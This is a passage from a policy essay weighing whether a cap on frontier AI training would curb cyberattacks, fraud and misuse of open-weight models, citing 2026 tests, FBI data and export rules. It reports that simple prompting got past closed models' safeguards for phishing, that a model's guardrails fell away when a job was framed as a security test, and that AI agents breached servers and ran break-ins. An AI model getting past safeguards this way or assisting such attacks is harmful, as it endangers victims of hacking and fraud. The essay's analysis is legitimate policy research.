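A cap on large training runs would not by itself stop open models from getting better at hacking, because Z.ai made this improvement without a new large run. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training of old models might have prevented it. But even if GLM-5.3 used all its weights for every token, the limit would allow training on about 52 billion tokens. A company whose post-training used fewer tokens than that could have made the same improvement legally, with inspectors' approval.

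Later tests of GLM-5.3 gave conflicting results on how close it came to the frontier. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security, had it attempt 13 multi-stage attacks. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. But Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, just below the 14% for its own restricted model, Mythos. Anthropic has argued that open weights are riskier than closed ones, so the result suits its position, but it also makes Mythos look less special.

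The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The estimates combine different sets of tests, and the two- or three-month difference between them is no larger than the differences within AISI's own study.

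The gap is narrower still for finding flaws in ordinary web applications. The Israeli company A Security planted 14 flaws in each of its purpose-built test sites and ran several models through the same attack software. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, found 13 of the 14 flaws (93%) in every run, while GLM-5.3 and the best closed model in the test, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 12 (86%), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek cost $0.81 per flaw, compared with between $9.54 and $31.85 for the closed models. These figures exclude parts of the system, such as the initial search for places to look.

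The testing company Vals also found that DeepSeek performed nearly as well as Daybreak, a closed model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners. DeepSeek completed an average of 73% of the tasks across two simulated corporate attacks, compared with 81% for Daybreak (The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*).

### What a freeze would keep behind access controls

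Closed frontier models improved again in the autumn. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on a test that uses real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

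On 1 December, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated research company that AISI spent five months building, with much stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the protected part of the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

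Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats. The models' safeguards were off. No human or AI was monitoring the network, and one of Windows' protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Zero Energy also lacked the cloud services and employees that real companies have. But Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). AISI regards the results as a minimum because better software around the models, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them.

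No published test has shown an open model doing anything comparable. A freeze at the end of 2026 would leave this ability with a few companies that can refuse requests and close accounts. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is still a lot if an attacker can keep trying, though OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

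Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Help Net Security quotes him basing this on AISI's estimate that open models trail by four to six months. His forecast would roughly hold if only the American companies stopped, but a worldwide cap would push the date back. GLM-5.3 suggests that post-training alone can close some of the gap, but it doesn't show how much. The difference between failing Zero Energy every time and solving it every time looks large.

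### Attacks that used AI

Most of the recent attacks on record used ARTEX, a program that directs a language model through a break-in. The user gives it a target and a goal, and it divides the work among several AI agents. A Chinese security engineer published it in the summer of 2026 so that companies could test their own defences. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and state hackers had been using it since at least August, and that some intrusions had taken under three hours from the choice of target to high-level access. According to the FBI, ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*).

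ARTEX has no model of its own. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models it can connect to, and the operator chooses which to use. The table combines the attacks in iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* with other cases from 2026.

| Target | Attacker | AI used | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
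| Customers of the software company ConnectWise | Group aligned with China, according to Microsoft | ARTEX, model not reported | At least 162 customers compromised, of more than 2,250 targeted |
| Three South Korean banks | Chinese-speaking attacker | ARTEX and agents running on Anthropic's Claude Code (closed) | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| More than 90 organisations | South Korean gang | Mostly ARTEX, model not reported | 8.2 million records stolen, seven arrests |
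| More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | ARTEX, model not reported | At least nine compromised |
| At least 14 companies | One hacker | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (closed) | Partly automated break-ins |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents, during a test | OpenAI models (closed) | Servers breached |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions | Not reported | Not reported | Some online services down for days |

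Lawfare reported the case of the lone hacker. A security firm obtained his working files from a computer he was using to launch attacks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission, again without naming a model.

In every case where the reports name a model, it is closed, but the FBI found that attackers favored open-weight models in the ARTEX installations they controlled. Chinese models were the most common there, and the DeepSeek Flash family dominated because it was cheap and capable enough, and had no visible guardrails when the user presented the job as a security test (The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*). Closed models may show up more in individual cases partly because their developers keep records.

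The FBI's sample is also biased, since careless attackers are easier to examine than careful ones. But it's still the best evidence of what ordinary attackers use, and most of them chose a small, cheap model. If a lack of frontier ability were holding them back, more of them would presumably have gone to the trouble of getting it. A rule that prevented the development of the next Astra would have made little difference to them.

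Many of these attackers were probably not running DeepSeek on their own machines. ARTEX connects to outside providers, and renting access to an open model is easier than buying chips. A provider can cut off a customer, but anyone else may host the same weights, so the customer can switch to another provider. Bans work better on closed models, but Amazon found a group using ARTEX to steal the digital keys that paying customers use to access AI models, then using those keys to run the search for more. The developer of a closed model can cancel a stolen key only after someone notices the theft.

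In July, Lawfare judged that open-weight models could speed up expert hackers but not run a whole campaign by themselves. By November the FBI was warning about novices. Open models had improved in between, but so had the software that directs them, which a training cap doesn't cover. Withdrawing one such program, ARTEX, had little effect. Its developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but other people had already copied and adapted it, and a commercial version exists. According to Shivam, Check Point Research identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX's control panel, 1,608 of them publicly reachable over the internet in November.

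### The same models in defenders' hands

Hugging Face's investigation in July is still the clearest case of open models helping a victim. Closed models, which included Claude Opus and Fable according to CBS News, blocked the investigation, and open-weight models made it possible. The closed models' filters had the same problem as Anthropic's biology filters, since an investigator and an attacker may ask for exactly the same thing.

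Open models were months behind the best closed ones at the time but still good enough for the job, which suggests that defenders don't always need the newest models.

Defenders can also use the models to find flaws before anyone exploits them. Lawfare reports that researchers are getting better at this with open-weight models, even though these are weaker than the best closed models. According to The Geek, Ryan Krishnan, the head of Vals, thinks the low price gives defenders a strong reason to choose open models. In his company's test, an attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with a closed OpenAI model. A small software company could afford to check every new version of its product at DeepSeek's price.

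A search by one model may miss flaws. In A Security's test, GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% of the flaws in an average run. Over three runs, GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once, but Gemini found only 93%. Some flaws seem to be hard for Gemini to find even with repeated runs. A defender who checks with one model may therefore miss a flaw that an attacker's model finds easily, so checking with two or three cheap models is a sensible precaution.

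### Patching

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and the people who run the software install the fix. The fix also draws attention to the flaw. In May 2025 the NCSC said that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. It now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours.

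An organisation is exposed from when attackers have a working attack until it installs the fix. The invented numbers below illustrate who loses when attackers speed up.

| Time the organisation takes to install a fix | Exposure if attackers need five days | Exposure if attackers need one day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25 days | 29 days |
| 7 days | 2 days | 6 days |
| 12 hours | None | None |

Faster attackers hurt the fairly diligent organisation most, tripling its exposure, while the slow one was already exposed for most of the month. For slow organisations, the bigger change is that more people can now carry out attacks, and cheaply enough to make small targets worthwhile. A freeze on frontier development would stop stronger models from further shortening the time attackers need, but if that time is already down to about a day, it can't fall much further.

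Some systems are never patched. The NCSC's annual report, as described in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, points to energy companies whose old equipment was never meant to connect to the internet. Much of it is difficult to patch. The NCSC advises replacing such systems or taking them offline, which a power company can't do quickly.

Many break-ins don't depend on a software flaw. According to the same report, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attackers exploiting an application open to the public, sending a deceptive email, using a genuine account or getting in through a remote-access service. Patching software doesn't stop an attacker from logging in with a stolen password. Passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret stored on the user's device, help a good deal, as does a second check at login, but each organisation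 has to adopt them itself.

### Which cyberattacks would survive a freeze

Restraining frontier AI development would not stop break-ins at badly maintained organisations, because the tools for them are already public and cheap. Expert hackers would also keep using AI to save time. Both kinds of attack would become more effective for a while, as people wrote better software to direct existing models and trained them further.

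These attacks should become less common against some programs. A frozen model can find only so many flaws in a program that doesn't change. If the program's maintainers run the same model first and fix what it finds, an attacker with that model has fewer flaws to exploit each month. New code brings new flaws, but the maintainers can check that code before they release it. Without a freeze, a stronger model would arrive every few months and find flaws that earlier searches had missed.

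In well-run companies, a freeze could turn the present rush into a problem that shrinks over a few years, provided attackers don't get much more out of the old models than defenders do. It would hardly help a hospital with unpatched machines and shared passwords, where attacks would fade only as fast as somebody paid to replace the equipment.

A freeze would make the most difference to unaided attacks on well-defended networks, as long as Astra's weights stay private and no open developer reaches the same level by post-training. Open models would probably have to lag for years rather than months, because many organisations patch slowly. Testing the best open model on Zero Energy after each new release would show whether the gap remained. If an open model solved it reliably, a freeze would come too late for this kind of attack as well.

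## Fraud and impersonation

Fraud requires a much less capable model than hacking does. A scammer needs to write a believable message, keep the conversation going and collect the money, and models from 2024 could already do the first two. A training cap would therefore do less to prevent fraud than to prevent almost any other misuse.

### What a scammer needs from a model

Scam gangs used to need people who could write well in the victim's language, and the best scam emails took research on each target. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether a model could do both jobs. They randomly assigned 101 people, recruited mostly through university flyers and mailing lists, to get one of four kinds of phishing email. Among people sent an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked the link.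 The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails with some human help.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI's true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 72%. The AI system also wrote a separate email for each person, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. The test is therefore a poor comparison of writing skill, but it gives a fair picture of what each method can do at scale, since no expert has time to research thousands of strangers. The test also measured clicks, which don't necessarily lead to theft.

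The system mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and simple prompting got past their safeguards. Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by months, so downloadable models have probably been good enough for this since 2025.

Some frauds need weeks of conversation. In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts somebody online, then steers them to a fake investment site. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked inside these operations, most of them trafficking victims whom gangs had forced to chat from scripts in guarded compounds. The gangs already used language models widely. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding targets and winning their trust, which is mostly text conversation.

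Gressel and colleagues then had 22 people chat for a week with a human operator and an AI agent, both presented as human. Participants trusted the agent more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human. Those figures represent ten people and four, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Still, the trial gives little reason to think the scripted workers have a skill the software lacks.

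The researchers also ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular safety filters, which detected none of them, apparently because each message looks like ordinary friendliness. During a freeze, keeping the strongest models behind their developers' filters could offer real protection against weapons work, but much less against a scammer whose requests look innocent.

Cloned voices and faked video come from separate, specialised models, and people could keep running the existing ones under the MIRI draft. The fakes don't have to be perfect. The FBI describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips didn't quite match the voice, and a cough could be heard but not seen. Video calls are rare in romance-baiting, and operators handle them with deepfake tools or a brief human stand-in.

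### What the FBI counts

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. About 85% of the losses came from fraud. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives separate figures for complaints related to AI.

| Type of crime | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 | 2025 losses in AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
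| Investment fraud | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion | $30 million (1.0%) |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $653 million | $929 million | $19 million (2.0%) |
| Government impersonation | $394 million | $798 million | $7 million (0.9%) |
| All complaints | $12.5 billion | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |

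In business email compromise, a criminal hijacks or imitates the email account of a colleague, supplier or lawyer to redirect a payment.

The AI column is a weak measure of how much fraud uses AI because it counts only complaints that refer to AI. It leaves out victims who never suspected that an online partner was a program, and it presumably includes people who lost money on a fake "AI trading bot" even if a person typed every message.

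The FBI thinks undercounting is the bigger problem. It compares the $632 million with the $8.65 billion lost to all investment scams and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the figures would also fit if most investment scammers used no AI. The interviews with scam workers are better evidence of undercounting, since the workers know which tools they used.

The totals include only what people report, and most of the reported losses are American. Complainants abroad account for almost $1.6 billion. The data also end in 2025, so they don't cover any effect of 2026 models on fraud.

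### Growth without better models

Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, about two and a half times their 2020 level, and ChatGPT only came out at the end of that period. From 2023 to 2025 they rose by two-thirds. Fraud was growing fast before scammers had chatbots, and at least by this measure it has grown more slowly since.

The breakdown by type doesn't suggest that better writing is driving the increase either. Fluent text and cloned voices should greatly help business email compromise, but losses from it rose only 3% in two years. Complaints about phishing and similar messages fell by 36%, though people may have stopped reporting them. Investment fraud nearly doubled, and most of that is cryptocurrency fraud, which the FBI attributes largely to the Southeast Asian compounds that use forced labour.

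Cheap models could still increase fraud a lot without becoming more persuasive, by making it profitable to target people who were too poor or too wary to be worth a worker's time. As an invented example, suppose that one such target in 1,000 eventually pays $20,000, so that each conversation brings in $20 on average. If a worker's time costs a gang $50 per conversation, these targets aren't worth pursuing. If a model that is no more persuasive than the worker can hold the same conversation for $1, the gang makes $19 on each one and will contact as many such people as it can find.

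This kind of growth in fraud losses requires only falling prices and gangs that learn from each other, and a freeze on frontier development would stop neither. Losses could therefore rise for years after a freeze took effect, and that wouldn't show that the freeze had failed.

The last stage of the scam would also limit gangs. In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, workers always hand a victim over to senior staff to take the money. Automating all the chat in the 300-person division would leave about 39 people, who could handle only a limited number of victims at once. The gang would save on food, guards and dormitories, and might pick richer targets, but it couldn't increase its takings many times over without automating the last stage too. Automation would at least reduce the demand for trafficked workers, but it would also leave the police with fewer compounds to raid.

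### What a stronger model would add

If persuasion kept improving with each new model, a cap might protect people from scams that are much harder to resist than today's. The best evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI and the University of Oxford. It compared six AI models, including GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-5.4 from 2026, with several kinds of human persuader, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, had a text conversation with a persuader whose identity they weren't told, and rated their agreement again.

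The AI models moved opinions about 14 points more than a conversation on an unrelated topic did. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points. Returning debaters reached 9.7 points after the researchers coached them using the AI that had beaten them. No human persuader beat the AI average by more than chance would explain.

The models' advantage came mainly from writing more. They wrote 294 words per message and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims a persuader made predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

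A scammer posing as a human can't fully use an AI's ability to give long, fast answers, because a new romantic partner who replied with 300 words of facts in under a second would seem odd. In the study, people found the AI more human-like when it was slowed to human speed, and it still persuaded as well as a coached debating champion. That is probably far better than an exhausted scam worker copying from a script. Scammers posing as investment advisers or customer-support agents have less need to limit the AI, since their victims expect long, quick answers.

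In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later, but this matters less for fraud than for charity because a thief only needs the victim to pay once. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't show that AI could talk somebody out of their life savings, because participants were deciding what to do with at most £1.

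An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that larger models are more persuasive, which suggests that a cap would prevent some improvement. But extra training aimed at persuasion also helped, and one such method made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, more persuasive. By the formula used earlier for fine-tuning, the MIRI draft would let somebody train that model on about 200 billion tokens without approval. A scammer could therefore make a more persuasive model legally under the draft from weights that are already public, and would have a record of which past messages got people to pay.

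A stronger model would probably help more with the work around the conversation than with the conversation itself. It might choose targets, build the fake investment site, open accounts and move the money with little supervision, which would remove the limit of 39 senior staff. Preventing this would be a modest benefit of a cap, because gangs already have people for these jobs. According to one of the trafficked workers, a replica investment site costs a little over $200 on a Chinese shopping site.

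### Checks on payments and identities

Defences that inspect messages are getting mixed results. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, a filter that wrongly blocked one in ten would still have a 15% chance of flagging none. Romance-baiting messages may contain nothing suspicious until the scammer asks for money.

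Checks on a payment work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the message. In March 2025, a pensioner in Missouri who was buying a property got an email that seemed to come from the title company handling the sale, and sent over $1.3 million to the account it listed. The FBI got the account frozen. Its owner was also a scam victim, and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government office in Oregon fell for a similar email and wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. They turned out to be false, and the sending bank recalled the money.

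The FBI doesn't mention AI in either case, and a false email was enough for both. This kind of confirmation check would also have worked against a perfectly cloned voice, provided the payer used a number or address they already had, because the number in the suspicious email would reach the thief.

Acting quickly also helps recover stolen money. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze stolen money in 3,900 cases, and froze $679 million (58%) of the $1.16 billion that thieves had tried to take. In one case, home buyers had wired over $449,000 to somebody impersonating their lawyers, and the whole sum was still in the account. These results suggest that victims would recover more if banks held large first payments to a new account for a day or two. The evidence is indirect, because the FBI can attempt a freeze only when a victim reports the theft while the money may still be within reach. The 3,900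 cases cover less than 6% of reported losses.

Cryptocurrency is the main gap, because banks can't recall payments made in it and it was involved in about 74% of the losses in AI-related complaints. Warning victims before they pay may work better. Under Operation Level Up, the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, including a man who was about to withdraw $750,000 from his retirement savings. Of those contacted, 78% didn't know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the operation saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each, but this depends on a guess about how much more they would have sent.

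Making banks refund victims would give the banks a reason to pay for delays and warnings, but it could also make customers less careful. The FBI's figures don't measure the effects of such refunds.

Identity checks look weaker, though not useless. Workers told Gressel and colleagues that gangs set up social media profiles using identities that cost $70 to $100 each. That is very little compared with the $118,500 that the average investment-fraud complainant lost. It would matter more to a gang that wanted to contact millions of poorer people at a cost of a dollar each, if platforms closed fake profiles after a few dozen approaches. At 50 approaches per profile, a $100 identity would add $2 to the cost of each approach, tripling it.

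### Why fraud isn't a catastrophe

Fraud is the clearest case of misuse that would survive a freeze, but it does not prove that a cap would fail. Casper's threshold of $1 billion for a major attack applies to a single event. Losses in AI-related complaints to the FBI totaled $893 million in 2025 and may already have passed $1 billion in 2026, but the 2025 total was spread across 22,364 complaints averaging about $40,000 each.

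The harm can be terrible for victims. Operation Level Up referred 38 of them to a specialist for suicide intervention in 2025. But the harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of people scammers deceive, one after another, and banks, platforms and police can respond as it grows. A pathogen, by contrast, spreads by itself from person to person. Even ten times the losses reported in 2025 would be less than 1% of American national income, and much of that money would change hands rather than disappear. The survival of romance scams under a cap therefore doesn't show that people would stay exposed to mass death.

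Fraud can help fund the larger dangers. The FBI says that North Korea has reportedly sent thousands of people abroad to trick companies into hiring them as remote IT workers, and that their wages help fund its weapons programme. These workers also use their access to steal company data. Employers can make this fraud harder by checking in person who they are hiring, whether or not anyone trains a better model.

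## Whether a regime could reach weights that are already public

Published weights would stay public under a training cap, so a government worried about their misuse would need other rules as well. No proposed rule would get the weights back. Some would make them harder to find or run, and others would stop developers from publishing the weights of stronger models.

### Why recall fails

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. If a developer had shared the weights with only a small group, Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to stop further spread, but it would be extremely hard to confirm that nobody had made another copy. If thousands of strangers have downloaded the weights, nobody knows who has copies. A person who obeyed an order to delete the file could not prove it. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem even for a model that never left its developer,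 because the developer's own staff could copy the weights more easily than an outside thief could.

Governments also can't rely on finding the hardware, because running a model takes few chips. Barnett concludes that if a released model fits on an unmonitored cluster, it could become "effectively impossible to prevent people from running inference". He thinks a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely be small enough to fit on one.

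His conclusion is about models that could cause or lead to a catastrophe, and nobody has shown that any model whose weights are already public could do so. Weaker models are just as hard to recall, but there is less reason to try.

### Which models fit on unmonitored chips

The sixteen H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total (16 × 80). Barnett estimates that a top open model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so it fits, leaving about 280 for the text it is processing.

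Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is a borderline case. It is slightly too big at four bits per weight. At three bits it takes up 1,050 gigabytes and fits, but compression that heavy usually makes a model's answers somewhat worse.

| Model | Weights | H100s needed at one byte per weight | At half a byte | At three bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 120 billion | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 4 | 2 | 2 |
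| A typical top open model | 1 trillion | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 35 | 18 | 14 |

The table counts only the weights, so running a model takes a little more memory than it shows. Lowering the limit to eight chips would exclude K3 but not a compressed trillion-weight model. A limit of four would exclude both but still allow GLM-5.3, which did better than K3 in hacking tests. Excluding GLM-5.3 would require a limit of one chip, which would still allow gpt-oss-120B.

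The limit also depends on how inspectors convert other chips into H100 equivalents. An American export rule from November 2026 counts arithmetic performance, which makes Nvidia's H200 equal to an H100 even though it has more memory, at 141 gigabytes. Sixteen H200s hold 2,256 gigabytes, enough for K3 at half a byte per weight. Barnett mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters to stop people from training large models across many small sites, and that cap would also close this gap.

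Even a limit on memory would not fully prevent use. Many large models activate only a small fraction of their weights for a given task, so a user can keep the rest in ordinary computer memory and load them when needed. This slows the model's answers, which matters much more to someone running thousands of hacking agents than to someone who wants advice on one experiment.

Barnett also suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steering them to cloud services, where inspectors can find the hardware. Organisations with sensitive data, such as hospitals, would lose some control over it if they had to rent chips. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* stresses that a company running an open model keeps its data on its own machines, under its own security controls. The rule would also not cover chips that people already own or have smuggled, and Barnett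 warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand.

### Banning further releases

A release ban stops stronger open models from being published but does not apply to existing ones. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, proposes such a ban in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He wants the United States to test both open and closed models and ban those that fail. He wrote in August that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models.

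*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiered release, in which a developer could publish more of a model when there was better evidence that it was safe. Licence terms are a poor substitute because developers can rarely enforce them. For example, Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

To increase open releases, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American companies legal permission to cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once these had passed an independent risk evaluation. During a freeze, such a schedule could steadily move abilities from closed models into public hands. The evaluators would need to judge models against a fixed standard of danger, not against whatever was already public.

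The closest thing to a release ban so far comes from China. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed requiring an export licence for the weights and core technology of any model that meets one of three conditions:

- it took at least 10^26 FLOP to train
- it has at least two trillion weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and that the largest had used about 2×10^25 FLOP. GLM-5.3 is also far below the size threshold, so the rule would reach a similar model only through its ranking. The ranking condition is broad, since ranking high in one narrow skill might be enough, but the draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts.

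The draft might also permit most releases. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the commerce ministry plans automatic licences for open-sourcing, though companies can't rely on this until the final rules appear. A separate item would prohibit exports of certain technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Consultation closed on 15 November, and the scope was still unsettled on 20 November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

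Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship without weights. The companies may have had reasons other than the proposed ban, such as the publicity about hackers using DeepSeek. It is also unclear how much of the missing ability users could restore by fine-tuning.

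These changes bear on the main objection to an American release ban, that it would not bind foreign developers. An essay in Just Security argued that shutting down American open models probably wouldn't slow China and would shift the world towards Chinese ones. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. The objection is strong if America acts alone, but weaker if Beijing restricts its own developers for its own reasons, which it seems to be starting to do.

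Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that banning Chinese models would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. A ban based on test results, whatever the developer's nationality, would be easier to defend against both objections. It could also satisfy Amodei, who told critics in August that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" (SiliconANGLE). American courts might still object. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

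### Hosting sites and cloud providers

MacCarthy would enforce his ban through the companies that distribute and run models, such as Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Critics reply that criminals would download the weights elsewhere. He compares this objection to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He says governments have banned guns anyway and made the public much safer.

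MacCarthy's comparison to guns is weak, because nobody can copy a gun for free. His other examples, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, are closer, since they involve files that people can copy. The law has not eliminated either, but it has made illegal copies harder to find on mainstream sites. He expects banned models to move to the dark web, where ordinary companies and users would rarely look for them.

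Such a rule would reach much current misuse. Many attackers who use the hacking program ARTEX probably rent access to open models from online providers, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of models without safeguards. If those sources closed, attackers would have to find another host, probably abroad, or buy their own chips. Some would give up, and others would make less money.

Someone planning a biological attack needs only one copy of a model and can spend a month looking for it. Hosting rules therefore work best against fraud and routine hacking, where convenience and price determine how many attacks happen, and worst against the attacks that could kill the most people.

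MacCarthy admits that American law cannot easily reach offshore companies, and wants an agreement with China. He notes that the two countries already work together against child pornography networks and scam centres. He also thinks the United States would have more leverage if it required every model, open or closed, to comply with safety rules to enter its market.

Requiring hosts to remove a short list of models that failed a test would affect few customers, but liability for hosting any Chinese model, which was part of the debate Lawfare described in early September, would affect a great many. The Manhattan Institute reports that by April 2026 Chinese developers' models handled more than 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that sends software developers' requests to many models.

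Even some opponents of restriction see a role for hosts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims, but argues that companies that provide access to models are often best placed to act.

### Export controls

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set the first American limits on exporting weights. It exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, however much computation was used to train it.

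The exemption made sense, because there is little point in guarding a model when people can download a better one. But each strong open release, from any country, would also remove controls from more closed models. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

Export controls are far more powerful against a closed model than against one whose weights are already public. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed restricted to approved American institutions, as National Law Review's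 *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported that month.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in the same month as the directive, and no letter could have made them unavailable. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

Chips are one such chokepoint. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that would provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Russia and about twenty other countries. The threshold equals roughly 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At half their peak rate, 750 H100s would take about five months to perform 10^25 FLOP, which is about what DeepSeek's V4-Pro took to train. K3, stored at half a byte per weight, runs on 18 H100s. The rule could therefore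 slow the training of the next strong Chinese model, but a customer could still run K3 on a small fraction of the computing allowed without a licence.

Export controls on the weights themselves would be more disruptive. Another essay in Just Security points out that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access. The controls would also do little about domestic misuse, since an American criminal who uses an American model isn't exporting anything.

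### Monitoring what people run

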